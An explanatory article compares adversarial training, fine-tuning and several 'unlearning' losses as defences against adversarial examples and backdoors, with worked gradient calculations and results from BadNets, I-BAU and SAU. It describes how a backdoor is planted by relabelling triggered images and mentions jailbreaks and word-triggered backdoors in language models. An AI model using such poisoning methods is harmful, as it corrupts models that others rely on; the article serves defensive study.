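# Unlearning adversarial examples as a defence, compared with adversarial training and fine-tuning

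## Adversarial examples, backdoors and the ways of training against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong or harmful output. Attackers make these inputs, but defenders can also generate them for use in adversarial training or adversarial unlearning. In adversarial training, the defender trains the model to give the correct output on them. In adversarial unlearning, the defender trains the model to stop giving the wrong output, whether or not the correct one replaces it. For example, if a classifier reads an altered stop sign as a speed limit, adversarial training teaches it to answer "stop sign", while unlearning only teaches it not to answer "speed limit", so "warning sign" would also be acceptable.

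Fine-tuning takes less compute and doesn't involve an attack. The defender trains the finished model a little further on a small dataset of clean examples or, for a language model, refusals.

### How a classifier learns

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and computes a score for each class, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, if a traffic-sign classifier gives scores of 2 for "stop", 1 for "speed limit" and 0 for "warning", the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability, in this case "stop".

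Training requires a single number, called the loss, that measures how bad an answer is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which for one picture is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. If the picture shows a stop sign, the loss is −log 0.665, or about 0.41. If it shows a warning sign, the loss is −log 0.090, or about 2.41. The loss falls to zero as p approaches 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

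The scores depend on the model's weights, which can number in the millions and which the formulas below write together as θ. For each weight, the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η · ∇θ L(θ, x, y)

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, L the loss and η the step size. Training repeats this step over many batches of labelled pictures and optimises only for low loss on those pictures.

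### Finding an adversarial example

An attacker can keep the weights fixed and use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels to change the picture so that the loss increases. The MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) give the example of a picture of a pig that a classifier labels as an airliner after a change too faint for a person to see. The change has to be limited, because otherwise the attacker could paste in a picture of an airliner. A common rule is that no pixel value may change by more than a small amount ε.

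The lecture notes use a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, to explain why such small changes are enough. An attacker who shifts each value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, raises the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so if the weights average 0.01 in absolute value, an ε of 0.03 raises the score by about 0.9. Neural networks are not linear, but many are piecewise linear, and one hypothesis is that this causes their adversarial examples. Random noise of the same size rarely works because most of its effects on the score cancel out.

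Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search within the limit. It repeats a short cycle:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
2. Move each pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit.

The third step is the "projection". *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a search with seven steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Each pixel could change by at most 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. Seven steps in one direction would change a pixel by 14, so the projection is needed to keep it within the limit.

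### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over pictures that nobody has tampered with. It puts no pressure on the model's behaviour at the worst point near each picture, so there is little reason to expect good behaviour there. The remedy is to write the attacker into the training objective. Problems of this min-max form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s, and two papers from 2015 had already applied a version to neural networks, with one-step attacks. The version that became standard is that of Mądry and colleagues, who used PGD as the attack:

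min over θ of the average, over pictures (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations δ that the limit allows. The inner step (max) finds the worst perturbation of each picture for the current weights, in practice using PGD. The outer step (min) is ordinary gradient descent on the perturbed pictures, with their correct labels. Training alternates between the two steps and computes new perturbations for each batch, because those that caused errors with the old weights may not do so with the new ones.

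Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, justifies the alternation under certain conditions, because the gradient for the outer problem then equals the ordinary gradient at the inner maximum. Neural networks violate those conditions, and PGD finds the inner maximum only approximately, so the case for the method is mostly empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same picture and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This suggests that PGD comes near the worst case, though there could still be a rare, much worse perturbation that gradient-based searches miss.

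Their CIFAR-10 model classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Ordinary training takes a network of the same type to 95.2% on unaltered pictures, so adversarial training lowered that accuracy by about 8 points. Robustness also depended heavily on the quality of the inner search. With a large perturbation limit, networks trained against a weaker one-step attack overfitted to it and had no robustness against PGD.

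### Backdoors

Unlike the weaknesses described so far, which nobody intends, a backdoor is an association that an attacker deliberately plants in a model. It makes the model give the attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The target class is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to inputs with the trigger, and a model with a backdoor is called a poisoned model.

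Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard image example in *BadNets*. They took a dataset of US traffic signs, copied some of the stop-sign images, added a yellow square the size of a Post-it note to each sign, relabelled the copies as speed-limit signs and trained a sign detector on the mixture. The trigger is the yellow square and the target class is "speed limit". On signs without the square, the poisoned model scored 89.3% on average, against 90.0% for a model trained on clean data, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary pictures would notice nothing wrong. With the square, it classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

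Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "bugs in non-malicious models", in contrast to backdoors, which an attacker introduces. They expected backdoors to persist even if adversarial examples could be prevented, because neural networks are meant to treat inputs with particular properties differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), likewise lists evasion (fooling a finished model with altered inputs) and backdoor poisoning as separate kinds of attack.

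An attacker normally computes an adversarial perturbation for a specific picture, whereas a simple trigger such as the yellow square works on any picture that contains it.

Backdoors and adversarial examples overlap, and the defences exploit this. A stop sign with a yellow square is an adversarial example for the poisoned model, because it is an altered input that gets a wrong output. If the perturbation limit is wide enough to include the trigger, a search for adversarial examples covers the backdoor as well as many unrelated weaknesses.

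### Jailbreaks, fine-tuning and the older sense of unlearning

A language model also ends in a softmax, but its classes are tokens, the words and word fragments that could come next in a text. Cross-entropy loss works as before, with the actual next token as the correct class. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway, for instance by wrapping the request in a role-play or appending a string of odd characters.

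This is the language-model counterpart of an adversarial example, and it too usually exploits a weakness that nobody planted. But ε has no obvious equivalent here, because a token can't be changed by a small fraction the way a pixel can, and an attacker may write a prompt of any length. Attackers can also plant backdoors in language models, with a word or phrase as the trigger.

Fine-tuning on clean data minimises the cross-entropy loss on a small set of correctly labelled, unaltered examples. None of them contains the trigger, so the loss doesn't directly penalise the backdoor. Gu and colleagues tested a similar method when they adapted a poisoned model of US traffic signs to Swedish ones. They kept the early layers, which extract visual features, and retrained the final ones from scratch on clean Swedish pictures. The adapted model classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6%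 of signs with the trigger. A model originally trained on unpoisoned data and adapted the same way scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The groups of neurons that responded to the trigger in the US model still did so in the Swedish one. This shows that a model can perform well on a new clean task and still have a working backdoor, but it is weak evidence about fine-tuning every weight, because the early layers were not retrained.

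Machine unlearning first meant removing the influence of chosen training data, such as one person's records after a deletion request, so that the model behaves as if it had never trained on that data. A defender who had the poisoned pictures could try to remove their influence in this way. Adversarial unlearning instead starts from generated inputs and trains the model to give a particular wrong output a lower probability.

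### Four measures

*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) evaluated backdoor defences with three measures common in this literature. The examples given for these measures are the paper's figures for a BadNets-style model on CIFAR-10 before any defence. Perplexity, a separate measure, is used for language models.

- Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The poisoned model got 9,132 of 10,000 right, an ACC of 91.32%.
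- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs that produce the attacker's output. Leaving out pictures that belong to the target class anyway, about 8,553 of 9,000 triggered pictures received the target class, an ASR of 95.03%.
- Robust accuracy on triggered inputs (R-ACC) is the share of triggered inputs that receive their true class. About 420 of the same 9,000 did, an R-ACC of 4.67%.
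- Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text; it is e raised to the average of −log p over the tokens. A model that gives every token in a sentence a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4 on that sentence.

For jailbreaks, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack prompts that get a harmful answer.

ASR and R-ACC add up to nearly 100% on the undefended model, but both can be low after a defence. Wei and colleagues tested fine-pruning, which deletes suspect neurons and then fine-tunes the rest, against WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the picture. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, fine-pruning cut ASR from 99.49% to 3.94%, but R-ACC was only 2.38%. Nearly all the triggered pictures had moved from the attacker's class to another wrong class, although the model still classified 53.84% of unaltered pictures correctly.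 A low ASR alone therefore doesn't show that a defence has restored correct classification of triggered pictures.

### What the defender has to work with

In most work on removing backdoors, the defender has full access to the weights of a finished model that someone else trained. The defender also has a small clean dataset, too small to train a good model from scratch. Wei and colleagues used 5% of the clean training data by default in their experiments, and Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, used as few as 100 clean samples. The defender does not know the trigger or the target class, and may not know whether there is a backdoor.

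Of the measures above, this defender can therefore compute only ACC, which a backdoor barely changes. Researchers can report ASR and R-ACC because they planted the trigger themselves.

Ideally, the defender would minimise the error rate on clean inputs plus the rate at which triggered inputs are classified as the target class. The second rate can't be computed without the trigger, so the defender uses generated adversarial examples in place of triggered inputs. Zeng and colleagues search for a single perturbation δ to add to every clean picture, whereas Mądry and colleagues search for a separate one for each picture. Because the target class is unknown, Zeng and colleagues look for the δ that most increases the loss on the correct labels, without aiming for any particular wrong label. A shared δ suits a fixed trigger such as a sticker, but it works less well when the trigger differs from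 picture to picture, so Wei and colleagues went back to a separate perturbation for each.

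## What it means to unlearn an adversarial example

Suppose someone has altered a picture of a stop sign so that a classifier gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.85, "stop" 0.10 and "warning" 0.05. A defender who wants to train on this picture has to choose a loss. The literature offers four main candidates:

- Cross-entropy loss on the true class, −log p_true, falls as "stop" becomes more probable. Adversarial training uses this loss.
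- Unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p_wrong), falls as "speed limit" becomes less probable.
- Gradient ascent on the wrong label increases the cross-entropy loss for "speed limit", which is the same as minimising log p_wrong.
- Entropy maximisation makes the model less confident in general. It minimises −H, where the entropy H = −Σ p log p measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes.

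Unlikelihood loss and gradient ascent both fit the definition of adversarial unlearning, because their formulas contain only the probability of the wrong class. A defender could use either without knowing that the picture shows a stop sign. Entropy maximisation also lowers the probability of "speed limit" here, but only because the model favours that class.

The table gives the gradient of each loss with respect to the three scores. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a negative number means training raises that score.

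| Loss to minimise | "stop" (true) | "speed limit" (wrong) | "warning" (other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log p_true | −0.900 | 0.850 | 0.050 |
| −log(1 − p_wrong) | −0.567 | 0.850 | −0.283 |
| log p_wrong | −0.100 | 0.150 | −0.050 |
| −H | −0.178 | 0.302 | −0.124 |

Cross-entropy raises "stop" and lowers the other two classes. The other three losses lower "speed limit" and raise "stop" and "warning", although "warning" is also wrong.

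### Deriving the gradients

All four rows follow from one property of the softmax function. The log-probability of class k is its own score minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials:

log p_k = z_k − log Σ e^(z_j)

The log-probability of class k is log p_k = z_k − log Σ_j exp(z_j), where z_j is the score for class j. If z_i rises slightly, the log-sum term grows at the rate p_i, while z_k grows at the rate 1 if i = k and doesn't change otherwise. So the derivative of log p_k with respect to z_i is 1 − p_i if i = k and −p_i for every other class.

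Cross-entropy on the true class is −log p_true, and its minus sign reverses these signs. The gradient is 0.10 − 1 = −0.90 for "stop", 0.85 for "speed limit" and 0.05 for "warning". Gradient ascent on the wrong label minimises log p_wrong, which has no minus sign, so the signs stay as they are. Its gradient is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15 for "speed limit", −0.10 for "stop" and −0.05 for "warning".

The gradient of the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), is the gradient-ascent row multiplied by p/(1 − p), which is the derivative of the loss with respect to log p. Here the factor is 0.85/0.15, or 5.67, which gives −0.567, 0.85 and −0.283. For entropy, the same method gives p_i(log p_i + H) for each class, with H = 0.518 for this picture.

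Each row adds up to zero. This is a useful check, because adding the same amount to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Where unlikelihood loss comes from

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced unlikelihood loss in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their baseline model always chose the most probable next token, about 43% of the four-token sequences in its output were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Ordinary training only raises the probability of the token that comes next. They added a penalty of −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives a token, for tokens that had already appeared in the text, and in a second stage for repeated sequences in the model's own output. With both penalties, the share of repeats fell to 5.1%. Perplexity rose only from 24.59 to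 25.37, so the model predicted ordinary text nearly as well as before.

They always combined the penalty, which makes the unwanted output less likely, with cross-entropy on the actual next token, which makes the wanted output more likely. Wei and colleagues applied a similar penalty to adversarial examples in their backdoor defence.

### How hard each loss pushes

Since the unlikelihood gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient times a positive number, both losses move the scores of a single picture in the same direction. They differ in how hard they push. For unlikelihood loss, the gradient on the wrong class's score is p_wrong. For gradient ascent it is 1 − p_wrong. The two are equal at a probability of 0.5 and diverge on either side of it:

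| Probability of the wrong class | Unlikelihood gradient | Gradient-ascent gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Unlikelihood loss pushes hardest on confident errors and fades as they disappear, approaching its minimum of zero as p_wrong approaches zero. Gradient ascent pushes weakly on a confident error at first, then harder as p_wrong falls. It never stops, because its loss, log p_wrong, has no minimum. The loss is −4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and −9.2 at 0.0001. At 0.0001, the classifier almost never outputs the wrong label, "speed limit", so further training changes the weights for no benefit.

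The difference grows when the defender trains on many pictures at once. Suppose a batch contains one picture whose wrong class still has a probability of 0.94 and another whose wrong class is already down to 0.01, so it has almost nothing left to unlearn. Unlikelihood loss pushes down the wrong class's score 94 times as hard for the first picture as for the second. Gradient ascent pushes about 16 times as hard for the second as for the first.

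Most of the evidence on the effects of gradient ascent comes from language models, because developers have used it to make them forget chosen training texts. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) compared 14 unlearning methods but left out plain gradient ascent as "a degenerate boundary case, not a method". In a trial run, the loss on texts the model was supposed to remember exploded within tens of steps. By the end, the model produced noise and scored zero for general usefulness.

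*Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves for a simple type of network that the scores grow large as gradient ascent drives the cross-entropy loss towards its maximum, and that the weights and gradients can then diverge. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that the model can keep increasing the loss either by lowering the score of the unwanted token or by raising the scores of other tokens. It puts negative preference optimisation, a related loss for language models, in the same family.

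Researchers who use gradient ascent have to limit it. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) notes that they typically stop after a few passes over the data, before the model collapses. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) trains the model on the data to be kept at the same time, and takes smaller steps on the data to be forgotten. *Stable Forgetting* caps the size of the trained weights.

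Gradient ascent may do less damage to a classifier trained on adversarial examples. *AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) argues that forgetting methods of this kind are unstable because the data to be forgotten are ordinary and correctly labelled. A model can't be made to misclassify some of them and still do well on similar ones. But lowering the probability of the label "speed limit" for an altered stop sign doesn't conflict with correct classification. This removes one cause of collapse, though the formula still has no lower bound, whatever the data are.

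### When another wrong class is ahead of the right one

In the first example, "stop" was the second most probable class, so lowering "speed limit" was enough to make it the likely replacement. Now suppose a different alteration leaves "stop" at 0.01, with "speed limit" at 0.94 and "warning" at 0.05. The gradients become:

| Loss to minimise | "stop" (true) | "speed limit" (wrong) | "warning" (other) |
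|---|---|---|---|
| −log p_true | −0.990 | 0.940 | 0.050 |
| −log(1 − p_wrong) | −0.157 | 0.940 | −0.783 |
| log p_wrong | −0.010 | 0.060 | −0.050 |
| −H | −0.044 | 0.181 | −0.137 |

Unlikelihood loss now pushes "warning" up five times as hard as "stop". Because 1 − p_wrong is the combined probability of all the other classes, minimising −log(1 − p_wrong) is the same as cross-entropy training with "stop or warning" as the correct answer. The upward push splits between the two in proportion to their current probabilities, so the class that is already ahead gets most of it and its lead grows.

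Suppose each step subtracts the whole gradient from the scores. Two steps of unlikelihood training then take the probabilities to 0.03 for "stop", 0.43 for "speed limit" and 0.54 for "warning", so the classifier now labels the sign a warning instead of a speed limit. With cross-entropy on the true class, three steps bring "stop" to 0.54. In the first example, two steps of unlikelihood training were enough to make "stop" the most probable class, at 0.50.

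A model can unlearn an error completely without learning the right answer. Whether it learns the right answer depends on which class it had ranked second, and neither unlikelihood loss nor gradient ascent contains any information about the correct class.

Gradient ascent makes this worse if it goes on for long. Once the probability of "speed limit" is near zero, gradient ascent still raises the logits of the remaining classes in proportion to their probabilities. The model therefore becomes increasingly confident in "warning", whereas unlikelihood training would by then have nearly stopped updating it.

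Adding a toward term helps. If the defender gives equal weight to cross-entropy on the true class and unlikelihood loss, the gradients in the second example add up to −1.147 for "stop", 1.880 for "speed limit" and −0.733 for "warning". "Warning" still rises, but "stop" now rises faster. Welleck and colleagues showed that, in general, the equally weighted loss raises every class except the unwanted one while the unwanted class has a probability above 0.5. Below 0.5, it raises only the true class and lowers the rest.

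These calculations assume that training can change the scores directly. In a real network, each training step changes weights used for every picture, so training on clean stop signs may also raise the "stop" score on the altered one. Finding out how often this happens requires an experiment that measures R-ACC as well as ASR, because the gradients on one picture can't show it.

### Lowering confidence in general

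Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Unlearning*, present a method with nearly the same name as the backdoor defences but a different purpose. They wanted better accuracy on ordinary test pictures, and did not set out to stop an attacker. Their method, RCAD (reducing confidence along adversarial directions), adds a few lines to normal training:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of a training picture.
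2. Take one very large step in the direction that raises the loss, about ten times the size usual in adversarial training.
3. Train with cross-entropy on the original picture and maximise entropy on the altered one.

After such a large step, the picture no longer resembles the original. Adversarial training would keep the old label, but Setlur and colleagues argue that the correct label is now uncertain, so the model should maximise entropy by spreading its probability evenly across the labels. In their view, the adversarial direction consists largely of spurious features, which are patterns that match the training labels by chance. The large step exaggerates those patterns, and maximising entropy then teaches the model not to rely on them.

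RCAD improved test accuracy in 22 of 24 combinations of dataset and training method, mostly by one to three percentage points, and the gains were larger when there was little training data. Training took at most 30% longer. RCAD also had higher test accuracy than adversarial training, as expected, since adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Setlur and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which keeps most of the target probability on the original label and spreads the rest over the other classes. On the same heavily altered pictures, it did about as well as RCAD on several datasets, so the entropy loss may not be the main reason for the gains.

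A small experiment shows why the step size matters. Setlur and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 20 points with one informative feature and several noisy ones. Ordinary training reached a test accuracy of at most 70% because the classifier relied partly on the noise. Further training with RCAD and a step size of 0.7 raised the accuracy to 100%. With a step size of 0.01, the classifier relied on the noise even more than before, because the slightly altered points still contained the informative feature and the entropy loss trained the classifier to ignore it.

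The entropy maximisation loss doesn't depend on which answer is right. If the classifier gave "stop" 0.85 and "speed limit" 0.10, entropy maximisation would lower "stop" exactly as strongly as it lowers "speed limit" in the first example. This is a problem for entropy maximisation as a defence, because defenders usually work with small alterations.

Unlike gradient ascent, entropy maximisation has a natural end point. Its gradient is zero when all classes are equally probable, at one third each in the example. The probability of "stop" therefore rises even when it starts at 0.01, but "stop" never becomes more probable than the other classes.

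*BLADE* (2026), a method for making language models forget training data, stops raising the entropy of the model's next-token prediction once it reaches a chosen fraction of its maximum. From then on, the loss and its gradient are exactly zero. The model ends up uncertain about the next token without having to treat every token in its vocabulary as equally likely.

### Other things that researchers call unlearning

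Several lines of research use almost the same words for different procedures. The closest in name is AMUN ("adversarial machine unlearning"), which Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues designed to make an image classifier forget some of its ordinary training pictures, for instance after a deletion request. For each picture, they find a nearby adversarial example by starting with a small perturbation limit and doubling it until PGD succeeds. They then fine-tune the model on that example, using the wrong label the model already gives it. Because this label differs from the original picture's, the model becomes less confident about the original. When they used AMUN to forget a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, attacks designed to identify which pictures a model was trained on did no better than guessing.

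For the altered stop sign, AMUN would use cross-entropy with "speed limit" as the correct answer. The gradient is 0.10 for "stop", −0.15 for "speed limit" and 0.05 for "warning", which is the gradient-ascent row with every sign reversed. A defender who chose AMUN because of its name would therefore strengthen the model's error.

*MUter*, by Liu, Xue and colleagues, also deals with deletion requests, but for adversarially trained models. A training picture affects such a model's weights directly. It also affects the perturbations that the model later trains on, because the inner search computes them for the current weights. Earlier deletion methods account only for the direct influence. MUter estimates both influences from second derivatives of the loss, then adjusts the weights to approximate a model trained without the picture. It aims to keep the robustness from adversarial training, so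 it does not try to unlearn any adversarial behaviour.

"Unlearnable examples" are pictures that their owner has altered slightly before publication so that a model trained on them without permission performs badly on normal pictures. Despite the name, they don't involve forgetting. In the best-known method, the owner looks for perturbations that minimise the training loss, the reverse of an attacker's search. The model then has little left to learn from the picture's real content. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, report that a network reached 94.45% test accuracy after training on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 24.17% after training on pictures altered with that method. Their own method lowered accuracy to 9.95%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes.

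Even among backdoor defences, "unlearn" has more than one meaning. In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) "unlearn" by maximising the model's error on a few clean pictures, which deliberately damages its normal behaviour. This is the first stage of a procedure that finds the neurons carrying the backdoor and deletes them.

Neural Cleanse, an earlier backdoor defence, reconstructs a likely trigger, adds it to clean pictures and fine-tunes the model on them with their true labels. *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (2024) calls this "naïve unlearning". It does the same with a different method for finding the trigger, and updates only the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers. Both methods use cross-entropy loss on the true class, so the gradient for the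 altered stop sign would be the first row of the table. By the definitions used here, both are adversarial training with a reconstructed trigger as the perturbation.

The same is true of Zeng and colleagues, although "adversarial unlearning" is in the title of their paper. Once they have found their shared perturbation, they train the model to give the correct labels despite it. Readers therefore can't tell which loss a method uses from the word "unlearning" in a paper's title, and a comparison between "unlearning" and adversarial training may actually compare two versions of adversarial training.

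## Which adversarial examples need to be unlearned

To remove a backdoor, a defence only has to stop the model from assigning the target class to images that contain the trigger. It can leave the model's other weaknesses in place. Adversarial training goes further. It corrects every adversarial example the search finds within the perturbation limit, and it usually lowers clean accuracy.

If the defender had some triggered pictures, they wouldn't need to search for examples to unlearn. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) covers this case. The defender splits a dataset into clean and poisoned pictures and runs gradient ascent on the poisoned ones, with a penalty on weight changes to keep the ascent from going too far.

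Usually the defender has only clean pictures and must search for perturbations. Zeng and colleagues narrow the search by using one perturbation for all pictures. Wei and colleagues look for perturbations that cause the same error in the poisoned model and the model being repaired.

### One perturbation for all pictures

The method of Zeng and colleagues is called Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU). Its premise is that one trigger works on all inputs, as the yellow square does on stop signs. The defender therefore solves this min-max problem:

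min over θ of { max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ C of [ average over clean pictures (x, y) of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] }

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation and C is the limit on it. Unlike in adversarial training, the maximum is taken outside the average. Suppose a yellow square fools the model on 95 of 100 pictures, and each picture also has a perturbation that fools the model on that picture alone. Much of adversarial training would consist of teaching the model to resist those individual perturbations. They have little effect on I-BAU's search, because each raises the loss on only one picture in 100.

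Older defences such as Neural Cleanse find the trigger and train against it in separate stages, and they assume that the attacker targets only a few classes. I-BAU doesn't need that assumption, because it searches for triggers without specifying which wrong label they should produce.

A single perturbation also helps the repair generalise to new pictures. For linear models, Zeng and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error rate on unseen perturbed pictures. The bound is the error rate on the defender's own perturbed pictures, counting correct classifications with a small margin as errors, plus terms proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of clean pictures. They compare it with an earlier bound for perturbations chosen separately for each picture, in which one of these terms has an extra factor of √d, where d is the number of pixel values. For a 32 by 32 pixel colour picture, √d is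 about 55.

### Why alternating updates are unstable

The obvious way to solve the problem is to alternate between the two steps, as in adversarial training. Zeng and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor, using an existing algorithm to find perturbations that work on many pictures. Over 20 runs, the attack success rate tended to fall, but slowly and erratically, and it varied widely between runs.

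They give two reasons. First, the existing algorithm computes a perturbation for each picture and adds the perturbations together, so they can cancel out. If one brightens a pixel by 0.1 and another darkens it by 0.1, their sum leaves the pixel unchanged. Second, the search stops short of the true maximum, so Danskin's theorem doesn't justify treating δ as fixed while updating the weights.

Write H for the average loss and δ(θ) for the perturbation that the search returns when the weights are θ. The full gradient then has two parts:

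dH/dθ = ∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ

The first part is the direct effect of the weights on the loss. The second part arises because changing the weights also changes the perturbation that the search would return. If the search has reached a point where the loss is flat in δ, the second part is zero because ∂H/∂δ is zero. If the search stops before then, the second part is usually not zero, but alternating updates still leave it out.

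I-BAU puts it back. The difficulty is dδ/dθ, because tracing it through every step of the search would take a lot of memory. The implicit function theorem gives a formula that depends only on where the search ended:

dδ/dθ = −(∂²H/∂δ²)⁻¹ · ∂²H/∂δ∂θ

Zeng and colleagues call the resulting gradient the implicit hypergradient. For example, suppose the loss is H = θδ − δ²/2, where θ is a single weight and δ is a one-number perturbation. For a given θ, H is largest at δ = θ, where it equals θ²/2. The correct gradient is therefore θ, which is 2 when θ = 2. Now suppose the search stops early, at δ = 1. The direct part is ∂H/∂θ = δ = 1, only half the correct value. The formula gives dδ/dθ = 1, and ∂H/∂δ = θ − δ = 1, so the correction adds 1 × 1 and brings the total to the correct value of 2.

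The correction is exact here because this H is quadratic, but for a neural network it is an approximation. The formula for dδ/dθ strictly holds only where ∂H/∂δ is zero, and there the correction makes no difference. Zeng and colleagues justify using it elsewhere by analogy with optimisation methods that tolerate inaccurate second derivatives. Their convergence proof assumes a form of convexity that neural networks generally lack. Better evidence comes from the same 20-run comparison, in which the attack success rate fell faster and more smoothly with I-BAU.

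In each round, I-BAU starts the perturbation at zero, runs the search, approximates the correction with a few steps of an iterative solver (five in most of the experiments) and updates the weights. It never computes the full matrix of second derivatives.

### Comparing the model with its poisoned original

Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), the method of Wei and colleagues, drops the premise that one perturbation works on all pictures. It narrows the search with something the defender already has, an unchanged copy of the poisoned model. The argument has three premises:

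1. The goal is a low backdoor risk, which is the attack success rate on the defender's own clean pictures from outside the target class, once they carry the trigger.
2. The trigger lies inside the perturbation set S, which contains all the changes that the search may make. For every clean picture, subtracting the original from the triggered version must give a member of S.
3. The trigger works on the poisoned model, at least for most pictures.

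The second premise alone justifies adversarial training as a backdoor defence. The adversarial risk is the share of those same pictures for which some perturbation in S makes the model predict any wrong class. If the trigger still fools the model on a picture, that picture counts towards the adversarial risk too, because the trigger is a perturbation in S. So the backdoor risk can't exceed the adversarial risk, and reducing the adversarial risk to zero would remove the backdoor.

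But the adversarial risk can be much larger than the backdoor risk. When Wei and colleagues tried adversarial training on a poisoned Tiny ImageNet model, the backdoor risk fluctuated and accuracy fell considerably. They concluded that many adversarial examples do not help remove a backdoor.

To identify the ones that do, they compare the outputs of the two models. Suppose the model under repair reads an altered stop sign as "speed limit". There are three possibilities for the poisoned model:

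- It also answers "speed limit". The picture is then a shared adversarial example, which by definition leads both models to the same wrong class.
- It answers "stop", so only the model under repair makes an error.
- It answers "warning", so both models are wrong but in different ways.

When the trigger works on the poisoned model, that model predicts the target class. If the trigger also fools the model under repair, both models predict the same wrong class, so the triggered picture is a shared adversarial example. If the models predict different classes for an altered picture, the picture either doesn't carry the trigger or carries it without effect, so unlearning it wouldn't lower the backdoor risk.

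Some pictures may resist the trigger even in the poisoned model, and for these the comparison gives no guidance. Wei and colleagues therefore define a mixed quantity, the sub-adversarial risk. It counts a picture on which the trigger works in the poisoned model only if it has a shared adversarial example, and counts a resistant picture if it has any adversarial example at all. This gives a chain:

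backdoor risk ≤ sub-adversarial risk ≤ adversarial risk

The first inequality holds because the sub-adversarial risk counts every picture on which the trigger still fools the model under repair. If the trigger also fools the poisoned model, the triggered picture is a shared adversarial example. If it doesn't, the original picture is resistant, and the risk counts it because the triggered picture is an adversarial example for the model under repair. The second inequality holds because every shared adversarial example is also an adversarial example, so the adversarial risk counts every picture that the sub-adversarial risk does.

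### An invented example with ten pictures

Suppose the defender has ten clean pictures, none of them from the target class, and the trigger fools the poisoned model on all ten. Partway through the repair, the model under repair stands as follows:

| Pictures | Trigger still works | Shared adversarial example exists | Any adversarial example exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3–4 | no | yes | yes |
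| 5–9 | no | no | yes |
| 10 | no | no | no |
| Risk | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Of the ten pictures, the backdoor affects two (a backdoor risk of 0.2), but the defender can't identify them without the trigger. Adversarial training would use nine pictures (an adversarial risk of 0.9), while unlearning shared adversarial examples would use four (a sub-adversarial risk of 0.4).

Unlearning pictures 3 and 4 does not help remove the backdoor. Both models may have inherited the same ordinary weakness, such as a tendency to mistake a blurred cat for a dog. If another method had identified the target class, the defender could ignore shared errors that lead to other classes. Wei and colleagues prove that the resulting bound is at least as tight. If the shared error on picture 3 led to the target class and the one on picture 4 did not, the bound would be 0.3.

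If the defender now removes every shared adversarial example, the sub-adversarial risk falls to zero, so the backdoor risk must also be zero. The adversarial risk could still be 0.9, because all nine pictures could have perturbations that cause errors, as long as the poisoned model doesn't make the same errors. The triggered versions of pictures 1 and 2 could also move to a different wrong class, which would give an ASR of zero without raising R-ACC.

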